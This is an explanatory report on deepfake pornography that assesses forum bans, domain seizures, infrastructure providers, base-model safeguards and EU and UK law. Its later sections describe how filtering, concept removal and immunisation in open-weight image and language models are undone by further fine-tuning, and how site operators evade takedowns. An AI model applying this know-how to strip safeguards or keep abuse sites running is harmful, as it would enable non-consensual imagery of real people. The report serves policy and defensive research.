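Harm depends on who is in a picture, who sees it and what its maker does with it, so it may not fall in line with the number of users. If 1,000 people stop making pictures of an actress, but one man keeps making pictures of his former girlfriend and sending them to her employer, the number of users has fallen by over 99% and the former girlfriend is no better off. Harm can also fall while a picture stays online. A picture that survives on an obscure forum may do less damage than before if it no longer appears in searches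 for the victim's name.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose people use the likeness models on a site 1,000 times a month, and the site then bans them. Volunteers upload some of the models elsewhere. They choose popular ones, which accounted for half of the former demand, so at most 500 uses a month could continue. But only 40% of users find the new site and follow the models there, so the use that survives is

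0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 uses a month

or 20% of the original. People who saved their own copies add to this. If they account for another 80 uses, the total is 280, or 28%.

Counting files would give a very different impression. The volunteers might have saved only a tenth of the models, because a few popular ones can satisfy much of the demand. It could then be accurate to report either that 90% of the models had gone or that the models people wanted were still available, but neither would suggest anything close to the 28%.

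Multiplying the two percentages also assumes that people who follow the models want the same ones as people who don't. If the 40% who follow all want models that were saved, 400 uses continue, but if they all want models that nobody saved, none do. So a researcher who knew both percentages exactly could say only that between 0% and 40% of use had moved to the new site.

Total use can also fall without reducing the worst cases. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 uses targeted someone the user knew, and these users were determined enough to continue. All 50 of those uses would remain despite the 72% fall in total use.

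### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. Turner writes in *Notorious Deepfake Porn Site Mr. Deepfakes Shuts Down for Good* that the site reportedly had 13 million visitors a month at its peak.

The software became much better and easier to use over the seven years in which the site grew, so the growth alone doesn't show that the ban failed completely. The site's size should be compared with how large the forum would have become if Reddit had kept it, since far more people could have come across it there while looking for something else. Nobody seems to have estimated that size.

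MrDeepFakes had millions of viewers, but only 1,880 people ever posted there, by a count that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. If a ban drove away most of the viewers but all 1,880 posters carried on elsewhere, a count of posts would miss the drop in viewers.

MrDeepFakes had no other business to protect, so its owners had little reason to moderate it. But the move from Reddit also helped people who wanted to stop the forum, because a supplier could now drop it without inconveniencing anyone else, as one did in 2025.

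### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes posted a notice on 5 May 2025 saying it had shut down because it had lost a service provider and data, and warning that any site claiming to be a relaunch would be fake, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the videos and forums were gone, though the provider's identity and reasons were unknown.

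A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, of Princeton, treated the two events as a single event and studied activity on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. One was 4chan, where they looked at a board for sexual requests. They don't name the other two, to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with a deepfake section, and Website B is a collection of pornographic images that users sort with tags.

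Comparing posts before and after the closure wouldn't be enough, since a growing site gets more posts anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead used a method called synthetic control, which forecasts what a section would have done without the closure from what other sections of the same site did. The estimated effect in week t is

effectₜ = Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

Yₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and Yⱼₜ is the number in another section j, such as one for ordinary pornography. The weights wⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1. A program chooses them so that the weighted average of the other sections follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the closure. If that average still predicts how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the closure, any gap between the two afterwards is the effect of the closure.

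The forecast is never perfect, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the closure had affected that section instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the forecast became after the closure. A rank of 1 for the deepfake section means that its forecast worsened the most.

| Site and section | What they counted | Weekly difference from forecast | Rank |
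|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

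Some of these increases are large. The extra posts equaled about half of an average week's posts in Website A's deepfake section and about a third on the 4chan board. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and judged 86% to be requests for sexual fakes of real people. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

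Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law mainly moved activity to other sites. Their data do show that the two events didn't frighten people on these three sites into stopping, but there are good reasons to doubt that the closure caused most of the increase.

Uploads that moved from MrDeepFakes can hardly account for all of the increase. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the increase on Website A alone was more than five times that. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average in its last year, and a post on one site isn't equivalent to a post on another, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

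Activity on Website A also began to rise in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Its users might have been expecting the American law, or reacting to a British deadline of 16 March for websites to assess their illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the analysis back to that date, the estimated increase in posts hardly changed. This makes the increase more believable but doesn't show what caused it.

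Better tools could explain much of it. New open models for making videos and editing photographs came out in 2025. They would have made deepfakes easier to produce without much affecting the sections of ordinary pornography that the forecast relied on. The results from Website B fit this explanation. Its "AI-generated" section, which isn't limited to pictures of real people, grew faster than expected, but "Fakes" and "Celebrities" showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may have changed how they tagged their pictures, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

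The 4chan result is the largest but the weakest statistically. Because the ranking had only ten sections, the requests board had a one in ten chance of coming first even if nothing had happened. The whole site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April. However, Shultz cites Open Measures research that found the board's daily activity nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May 2026. If this growth had come from a single wave of people from MrDeepFakes, it should have levelled off sooner.

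The study counted only people who posted, so it doesn't show what happened to MrDeepFakes' viewers. Website A hides its deepfake section from anyone who hasn't registered. Registration is free, but someone who used to find MrDeepFakes through a search engine might never discover the section. The number of viewers could have fallen sharply while the number of posts rose.

Services that make fake nudes seem to have lost no traffic after MrDeepFakes closed. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten of the top nudify sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. That isn't surprising, because MrDeepFakes was mainly a place to show and commission deepfakes of celebrities, so a teenager who wanted a fake nude of a classmate had little reason to go there.

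### What happened to other banned forums

Research on other kinds of forums is more encouraging about bans. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied two forums that Reddit banned in 2015, one for mocking fat people and one for racism against Black people. More of the forums' members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the Reddit forums they moved to didn't become significantly more hateful. But the researchers couldn't follow people who left for other sites.

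Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit banned them. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who are bitter about their lack of sexual relationships. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. However, the Trump supporters' posts became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation, so their community was not necessarily less harmful after it shrank.

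These results probably apply to some parts of the deepfake hobby more than others. A hate forum consists mostly of conversation, which is less rewarding when fewer people reply. Uploading adapters to win approval is also less rewarding with a smaller audience, and a forum that attracts fewer newcomers will teach fewer people. But a ban does little to stop the people Open Measures found learning to make pictures privately, because an adapter works just as well without an audience.

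The closest comparison in which researchers measured harm separately comes from sex advertising. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe work by Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) on two large American advertising sites that shut in 2018, shortly after Congress passed a law against sex trafficking. Within months, foreign sites had significantly more advertisements and visitors. The closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. The comparison is limited because people who sell sex for a living have to advertise somewhere, while a hobbyist who loses a favourite site may switch to a different hobby.

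### Seizing web addresses

On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized the domain names of 12 sites that sold deepfake pornography. Its announcement, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), estimates that the sites and the people who sold videos through them had about 1,200 victims, mostly women in public life. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with a complaint from one victim. Prosecutors hadn't charged anyone, and District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites remained.

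When the authorities seize a site's domain name (its web address), visitors see an official notice instead of the site, and old links stop working. But the files may still be on the operator's server, and the operator can register another address. IWF's *Domain Analysis* describes criminals doing this with child abuse sites, often by keeping the name and changing only the ending, such as .com. Bragg's office says it will watch for the sites to return under other domains.

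The best evidence of an immediate benefit comes from Shultz's audit of European members of parliament, which found 147 members exposed. The New York seizures happened when the audit was nearly ready for publication, and Shultz reports that they ended the exposure of 19 of those members, about one in eight. The seizures helped those 19 even if every customer of the sites bought videos elsewhere the next day.

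Shultz also found that a seizure doesn't immediately clear search results. More than a month after authorities seized another large deepfake site, Google searches still returned 47 records from it. The links no longer led to the pictures, but a constituent or employer could still see a politician's name in a result from a deepfake site. Search engines could fix this by deleting all results from a domain as soon as authorities seize it.

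Federal authorities had carried out a similar operation in June 2026, when they seized the domains of CFake and SocFake. The two sites had published hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* quotes a Justice Department official as claiming that this had "halted the publication" of the forgeries. That was true at those two addresses, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the images reappeared elsewhere after this operation or the one in New York.

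These seizures also target celebrity sites, which are only part of the problem. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bragg mentioned domestic violence cases in which partners threatened to release deepfakes of their victims. Someone who makes such a threat needs only a picture and the phone numbers of the victim's family.

### The companies that keep the sites running

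A deepfake site relies on ordinary companies to register its domain and store its files, and may also use them to deliver its pages, handle its email or supply its advertisements. If many sites rely on the same few companies, those companies could close many of them at once and leave users with fewer places to go.

In *The Backbone of Abuse*, published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale (2026) studied the companies that provide internet infrastructure to sites hosting non-consensual intimate imagery. According to Cole's *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026), they collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts and found 88 such sites. They then used public web-analysis tools to identify the sites' providers. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites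 Running* (2026) gives detailed counts for the 38 sites dedicated to AI-generated imagery of this kind.

The most important company was Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attacks. It accounted for 34 of the researchers' 39 identifications of domain-name service providers, which direct visitors from a typed address to the right computer, and 33 of their 43 identifications of hosting companies. Some of the hosting identifications may be misleading, because Cloudflare often stands between a site and its visitors and can hide the company that stores the files. Google had issued security certificates for 31 of the 38 sites and accounted for half of the 40 advertising services identified.

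The companies' rules already forbid illegal uses. Google told Cole that it bans advertising on such content, but that it couldn't investigate without knowing which domains were in the study. Cloudflare and Proton, whose email service some of the sites used, didn't respond. WordPress objected that it only publishes free software that anyone can install, which is a reasonable defence for the software. Farid replied that a related business, WordPress.com, does host websites.

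Cloudflare can cut sites off. Novaknown points out that Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material, but no voluntary terminations of domains. The company has good reasons to be cautious about judging what is on the internet, but it takes little judgment to identify a site that advertises itself as deepfake pornography.

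The study maps the services but doesn't test what happens when a provider withdraws them. Some, such as security certificates, would be easy to replace because several organisations give them away. Others would be harder, and the end of MrDeepFakes shows that losing one provider can shut a site down for good if it also loses its data. But some operators have prepared for losing a provider. Website A, the forum in the Princeton study, uses several addresses, different registrars and a changing set of domain-name providers, and its infrastructure seems to be connected to Belize. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) similarly reports that nudify services depend on concentrated infrastructure but use complex payment arrangements to evade enforcement.

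Cutting off the most visible sites could still reduce the number of users. Morgan and colleagues found 34 of the 38 dedicated sites in the first two pages of Google's results. Some of their searches used a site's full address, so this doesn't show what someone would find by typing a victim's name. But these sites were not hidden from Google, and a site that has to hide from Cloudflare and Google will also be harder for casual visitors to find.

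### Are most users casual or determined?

Much of the disagreement about bans is over how much trouble users will go to. Determined users will find another site or learn to make the pictures at home, while even a small inconvenience will stop many casual users, so the effect of a ban depends on which group is larger.

The argument that users are determined relies heavily on the Princeton study and on how quickly MrDeepFakes replaced Reddit's forum. Both show that a committed core will keep going. But the people who rebuild a forum within a week are its most committed members, so they are a poor guide to how the rest behave. The Princeton study can't show how many people gave up, because people who give up don't post.

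Grok is better evidence about casual users. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, notes that Grok's surge of sexualised images came within days of X adding an image-editing feature to its main interface. Nudify services and open editing models were already available, so many of the people who made those images could have made similar ones the month before. The main change was that they no longer had to leave X to do it. If that convenience can increase abuse this much, making such tools harder to reach should be able to reduce it.

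That argument has a weakness too, because people who have got used to making such images may not stop when it becomes harder, now that they know what is possible and roughly what to search for. Also, many of Grok's images were of people in bikinis, so someone who tried it out of curiosity may have little in common with someone who trains an adapter on photos of a colleague. Bans on hosting sites probably do most to reduce casual use and least to protect someone whose abuser is fixated on her.

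Fear of the law could also discourage people, but the evidence conflicts. An article from the European Digital Media Observatory describes a search of about two dozen deepfake sites, which found that legislators were less likely to appear if their country explicitly outlawed this kind of abuse. Shultz's audit of 160 sites found no such difference. The larger audit deserves more weight, although laws against deepfakes can't do much about foreign sites, and a country may pass one because its politicians have already become targets.

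### A study that could settle it

Civitai's ban allowed a much better test, at least for celebrities. The site deleted its models of real people all at about the same time, and volunteers re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, so researchers could compare people whose models came back with similar people whose models didn't.

They would need to count the new sexual images of each person on several forums, before and after the ban. Cui and colleagues have already matched faces across thousands of pictures from 4chan, so this is technically possible. The basic calculation would be

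effect of losing the models = (change for people whose models stayed deleted) − (change for people whose models came back)

Suppose new images per person fell from 10 a month to 4 in the first group, and from 10 to 9 in the second. The effect would be −6 − (−1) = −5 images a month, which would be strong evidence that deletion works when copies don't reappear. If both groups fell by 1, the effect would be zero, which would suggest that the missing models hadn't mattered much. Improvements in tools would be less of a problem than in the Princeton study, because they would affect both groups.

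The volunteers probably saved the most popular models first, so the researchers would have to compare people depicted by models that had similar numbers of downloads before the ban. They would also have to measure the total number of pictures, because if someone who loses a model of one actress switches to a model of another that is still available, the comparison would show a large effect even though the total stayed the same.

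This study would measure only images that people post, so it would miss any they keep to themselves. It also wouldn't work for private individuals, because most never had a model of them on Civitai to delete. For them, the most useful evidence would be large annual surveys of victims, using the same questions each year, in countries where the authorities close nudify services and countries where they don't.

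## Can safeguards in the base model succeed where takedowns fail?

Safeguards in the base model probably can't succeed on their own, though they can make misuse harder. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can keep some material out of its training data, train the finished model to forget a concept, or try to make harmful fine-tuning fail. These safeguards are part of the weights, so users can't leave them out the way they leave out Stable Diffusion's separate filter. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so the main test of a safeguard is how much training it takes to undo it.

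### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI, which released the first Stable Diffusion, filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 (November 2022), leaving out images that software had scored as likely to be sexual. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to choose between a model that could draw children and one that could draw pornography.

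The company had to choose because image models can combine things they learned separately. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any.

Many users were unhappy with the filter. One, quoted by Creative Bloq, complained that it was "triggered by every other classical painting". A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a Discord group, told The Decoder that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain things. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. This was a reasonable answer to artists, but it meant the filter wouldn't stop anyone willing to do the fine-tuning.

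The filter had some effect. Later research found that Stable Diffusion 2 could still make explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues report that people used it for sexual content far less than earlier versions. Many people who made such content kept using an older version. In December 2023, a year after the filtered model came out, a Stanford report called the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for making explicit images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

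Users had reasons besides the nudity filter to avoid Stable Diffusion 2. The new version was worse at imitating celebrities and named artists, which Mostaque attributed to a change in how it processed prompts, and some users thought its pictures were worse in general. Nobody knows how many would have switched to it if the filter had been the only change.

### LAION-5B and the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

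The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public list of billions of captioned pictures on the web. David Thiel's Stanford report found that some of these pictures were CSAM. LAION withdrew the list and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

Cleaning the list could improve only future models. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) singled out Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had made with funding from Stability AI. Runway removed it from Hugging Face in the same week that LAION released its cleaned list. Runway said it was retiring old research models it no longer maintained, so the Stanford report may not have been the reason.

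The removal made little practical difference. By 7 September 2024, a community account had posted a copy on the same site, and in November 2025 Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for it. Many of these downloads were probably harmless, since a lot of hobbyist software was built around version 1.5. Hugging Face could easily have recognised an exact copy by its hash, so it presumably chose to allow this one.

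The discovery may have had more influence on what developers promise. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to removing CSAM from its training data and keeping pictures of children separate from adult sexual content. In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google pledged to follow similar recommendations from the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human.

### Does filtering survive further training?

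Creţu and colleagues tested what would happen if a developer removed pictures of children from the training data. They first compared more than 20 ways to detect children in captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of them, which would still leave millions in a collection of billions of pictures.

They then trained image models with and without this filtering. Testing for CSAM would have been illegal, so they paid people to judge whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless combination of two concepts. If a share r of a model's pictures succeed, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

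1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which implies that about 22% of attempts worked. After further training on 1,000 images, they needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered models. In a smaller test, filtering made no significant difference to likeness models of three child actors.

To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen, because it appeared only after the model's training. The model couldn't draw the character from its name or from descriptions, but after fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The researchers conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a child in glasses is a simpler picture than the ones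 they were worried about. But they also expect larger commercial models to be easier to retrain than the small ones they tested.

Results for language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of all documents. A more selective version passed these documents to a small AI classifier and used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' unrelated abilities.

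O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted 10,000 training steps (adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Further training had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

One reason for the difference may be that dangerous biology depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for this kind of knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. An image model that has never seen pornography has still learned a lot about bodies and skin, so it has less left to learn.

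Material for retraining is also much easier to find for images than for biology. The biology collection and exam questions used in these tests cost over $200,000 to make, and someone who wanted truly dangerous material might need expert help. Anyone can find pornography for free. Filtering is therefore probably a better defence against bioweapons than against fake nudes.

Even for biology, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, much as an editing model can take a face from a photograph. Computing costs are also unlikely to stop an attacker for long. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars.

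Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested O'Brien's models with a different attack and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse. Their training runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so the findings don't directly contradict the result for 10,000 steps. But the findings are a good reason not to treat resistance to one attack as proof of resistance to others.

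### Forgetting a concept, or refusing to relearn it

Filtering requires a developer to retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive. Concept removal is cheaper because it starts with a finished model. The developer adjusts the weights until a prompt that mentions, say, Van Gogh produces roughly the picture it would have produced without the name.

A concept removed from a model often comes back easily. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that removal methods tend to suppress a concept without eliminating it, and that brief fine-tuning can restore it. In tests for *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), one model relearned to draw a golf ball from only 50 images. Van Gogh's style took more images, and after one removal method it didn't return at all. The suggested explanation is that a style depends on more parts of the network than an object does.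 It isn't clear whether nudity is more like a style or an object in this respect.

Other researchers try to prevent the relearning, an approach they call immunisation. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model towards a forbidden ability, then changes the weights so that this fine-tuning achieves less. The developer repeats this until the simulated attacker makes little progress. The weakness is that a real attacker may use a method the developer did not simulate.

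Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested how much this matters. For image generators, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to imitate artists and measured how closely its pictures matched each artist's style. If U is the match after fine-tuning the original model and V is the match after fine-tuning the immunised one, then

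protection = 100 × (U − V) / U

A score of 20 means the immunised model imitates the style 20% worse than the original model does. Zero means no protection, and a negative score means the immunised model learned the style better than the original.

A method designed to protect several artists at once averaged 20.8 when the attacker behaved as the developer had assumed, but −5.3 when the attacker didn't. The other methods also lost much of their protection, and preparing for some departures from those assumptions didn't solve the problem. Even 20.8 is low if the aim is to protect a person from abuse, since a fake nude that looks a fifth less like her may still be recognisable.

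*Patronus* (2025) describes a more promising defence for image models. The defence reportedly resisted fine-tuning on sexual images and pictures of weapons, and its developers' tests included an attacker who adapted to it. Li and colleagues didn't test this defence, so it may be better than the ones they did test, but those also looked good in their developers' own experiments.

Defences for language models have similar problems. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six of them to four open models and kept training the defended models on harmful answers. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were some partial successes. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks damaged the model's general abilities. A delay can still be useful against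 someone who gives up easily, but a patient attacker only has to succeed once and can then share the file.

### What developers do before release

Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux, joined the IWF in March 2025, seven months after releasing FLUX.1, which hobbyists were already using for likeness adapters. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) is one of the more detailed published accounts of base-model safeguards and covers the newer FLUX.2 models. The company filtered out several kinds of nudity and pornography, as well as known CSAM, and then fine-tuned the models to suppress what remained. It also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try to make the models produce illegal or non-consensual images.

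Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, some with photographs attached. The suppression stage reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98%, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The differences are large, even considering that Black Forest Labs paid for the comparison. The smaller FLUX.2 models did best, which is useful because they are the easiest to run at home.

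But Cinder tested the models as released. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation couldn't directly measure how the models behave after fine-tuning or with an adapter loaded, though the company expects its safeguards to make both harder to misuse. It may be right, but given how other safeguards have performed, that behaviour was the most important thing to measure. The company also points to licences that forbid illegal uses and require filters, but it released two of the smaller models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has neither condition.

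Developers say less about the data itself. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law requires, describes the images used for FLUX 3 as "safety-filtered". It says the company removes illegal content by "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering", but not how much it removed or missed.

Alibaba says even less about Wan, the family of video models that hobbyists often use for sexual deepfakes. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Alibaba says in its technical report for Wan 2.1 that it filtered training data with a score for sexual content, but gives no details. Readers therefore can't tell whether the threshold was lenient or strict.

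It would help if developers fine-tuned their own models as an abuser might and published the results before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this a necessary step. Such tests are rare even for language models. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems* had identified only one leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers of image models could run a similar test without creating illegal material by using a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did.

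### Costs to legitimate users

Filters remove a lot of harmless material. The most effective child detector in Creţu's study wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children in one collection, and filtering with it removed over a quarter of the training images. Models trained on what remained drew older women when asked for a "mother". One model was also worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in the unfiltered data contained children. Better detectors and larger collections would reduce these problems but probably not eliminate them.

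Filtering out nudity affects painters, anatomy teachers and adults who make erotic pictures of invented people. They can restore some of the model's ability to draw nudes by fine-tuning it, as Mostaque suggested, but so can abusers. A defence that prevented fine-tuning on nudity would stop both groups, because a set of nude photographs doesn't show whether the model trained on it will later be used to draw an invented person or a neighbour. Immunisation researchers try to leave harmless fine-tuning unaffected, but here the harmless and harmful fine-tuning can be identical.

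### One permissive developer

If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, everyone can use it instead of one with stronger safeguards. This happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it may be happening with video. Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for ten families of open video models, and Wan accounted for 40% of the results in sexual communities but 16% in ordinary ones. On Civitai, however, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others, so people there seem to choose it mainly because it is good or popular. Weak filtering may explain part of its use for pornography, but it's unclear from these figures how much.

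Safeguards from other developers still matter if their models are clearly better than the permissive ones. Someone who wants convincing results then has to either use a worse model or get around the better one's safeguards. This benefit can take years to appear, though, because hobbyists may stay with an older base model if they already have plenty of adapters for it, as many did with SDXL.

Safeguards in base models can also make takedowns more effective. If a base model can already undress people in photographs, deleting adapters does little, and a hosting site would have to remove or restrict the base model, even for harmless uses. If the base model is bad at generating nudity, most people will need an adapter or a fine-tune that somebody else has made. A site can look for that file and delete it while keeping the base model available.

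## What does the law require of those who make, host or run these models?

Most laws on sexual deepfakes deal with images, so making or hosting a model can be lawful even if people mainly use it to commit crimes. But since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned many AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Britain has also drawn up offences for some of the tools, while US federal law still mostly concerns images. The rules differ for those who create, host, run or use a model.

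### What the European ban covers

EU law used to treat deepfakes only indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency, according to Euronews (2026). Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said people saw a "lacuna", or gap, in the law. The EU filled the gap by amending the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

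Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) forbid placing certain AI systems on the EU market, putting them into service or using them. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers CSAM.

A nudify app breaks this rule because undressing people is its purpose. A general image generator can break it too, if its provider hasn't added reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such pictures with it without "significant technical modification". The provider also has to correct misuse that it notices or that people report.

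The regulation's recitals, which explain the legal text, suggest cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* notes that these are examples rather than a checklist. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

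The ban on NCII is narrower than its popular name, the "nudifier ban", suggests. It doesn't apply to pictures of adults in bikinis, so it wouldn't have covered many of the images Grok made in early 2026, however humiliating they were. It also excludes cartoonish bodies and edits to an existing nude that don't make it more revealing, such as changing the background. Developers can still offer systems intended to make intimate images of real people if they have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

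The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

### Creators: is an adapter an AI system?

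An adapter file is probably not an AI system under the AI Act. The Act treats models and systems separately, and under its recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An adapter is even further from being a system than a complete model, because it can't make a picture until someone loads it with a base model.

If a company puts a general-purpose model on the market only as part of a system, the Act treats the model as being on the market too, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. But publishing a model alone doesn't make it a system. A creator who packaged an undressing adapter with a base model and a program that ran them both would probably be publishing a system. A regulator might also argue that an adapter with a link to the other parts counts as a system, but no court has decided this.

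Hobbyists may have a second defence, which is that their activity isn't commercial. Placing something on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, says that occasional supplies by hobbyists normally don't count. So someone who gives away one adapter is probably not covered, but someone who sells custom adapters every week probably is. Civitai's creators, who may earn a few cents in tips, are somewhere in between. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't help, because it doesn't cover prohibited systems.

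Data-protection law may work better against likeness adapters. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that models designed to reproduce information about the people in their training data contain personal data. Its example was a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. An adapter made to reproduce one woman's face is very similar, so she could probably object to it or ask for its deletion without proving that anyone had used it for pornography. The law exempts purely personal activities, but this would be a weak defence for someone who published the adapter publicly online.

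British law deals with some model files more directly. In February 2025, the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a CSAM image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes electronic information made or adapted to generate CSAM, so possessing an adapter could be an offence even though it isn't a complete system. An ordinary adapter made to depict an adult wouldn't count. After the Grok scandal, the government also promised to use the bill to ban making or supplying nudify tools.

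These offences are presumably now law, because the government used the same bill to require platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes that British requirement as newly enacted. But ministers usually bring different parts of an Act into force at different times, so prosecutors may not yet be able to use every offence.

Testing a model for CSAM can itself be a crime, so the British government also proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under set conditions. This wouldn't help an independent researcher, or a small hosting site that wanted to check its own files, unless ministers authorised them too.

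The EU ban also allows some testing, and its recitals mention red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the exception applies only where national law provides a "without right" defence, so a test that is lawful in one EU country could be legally risky in another.

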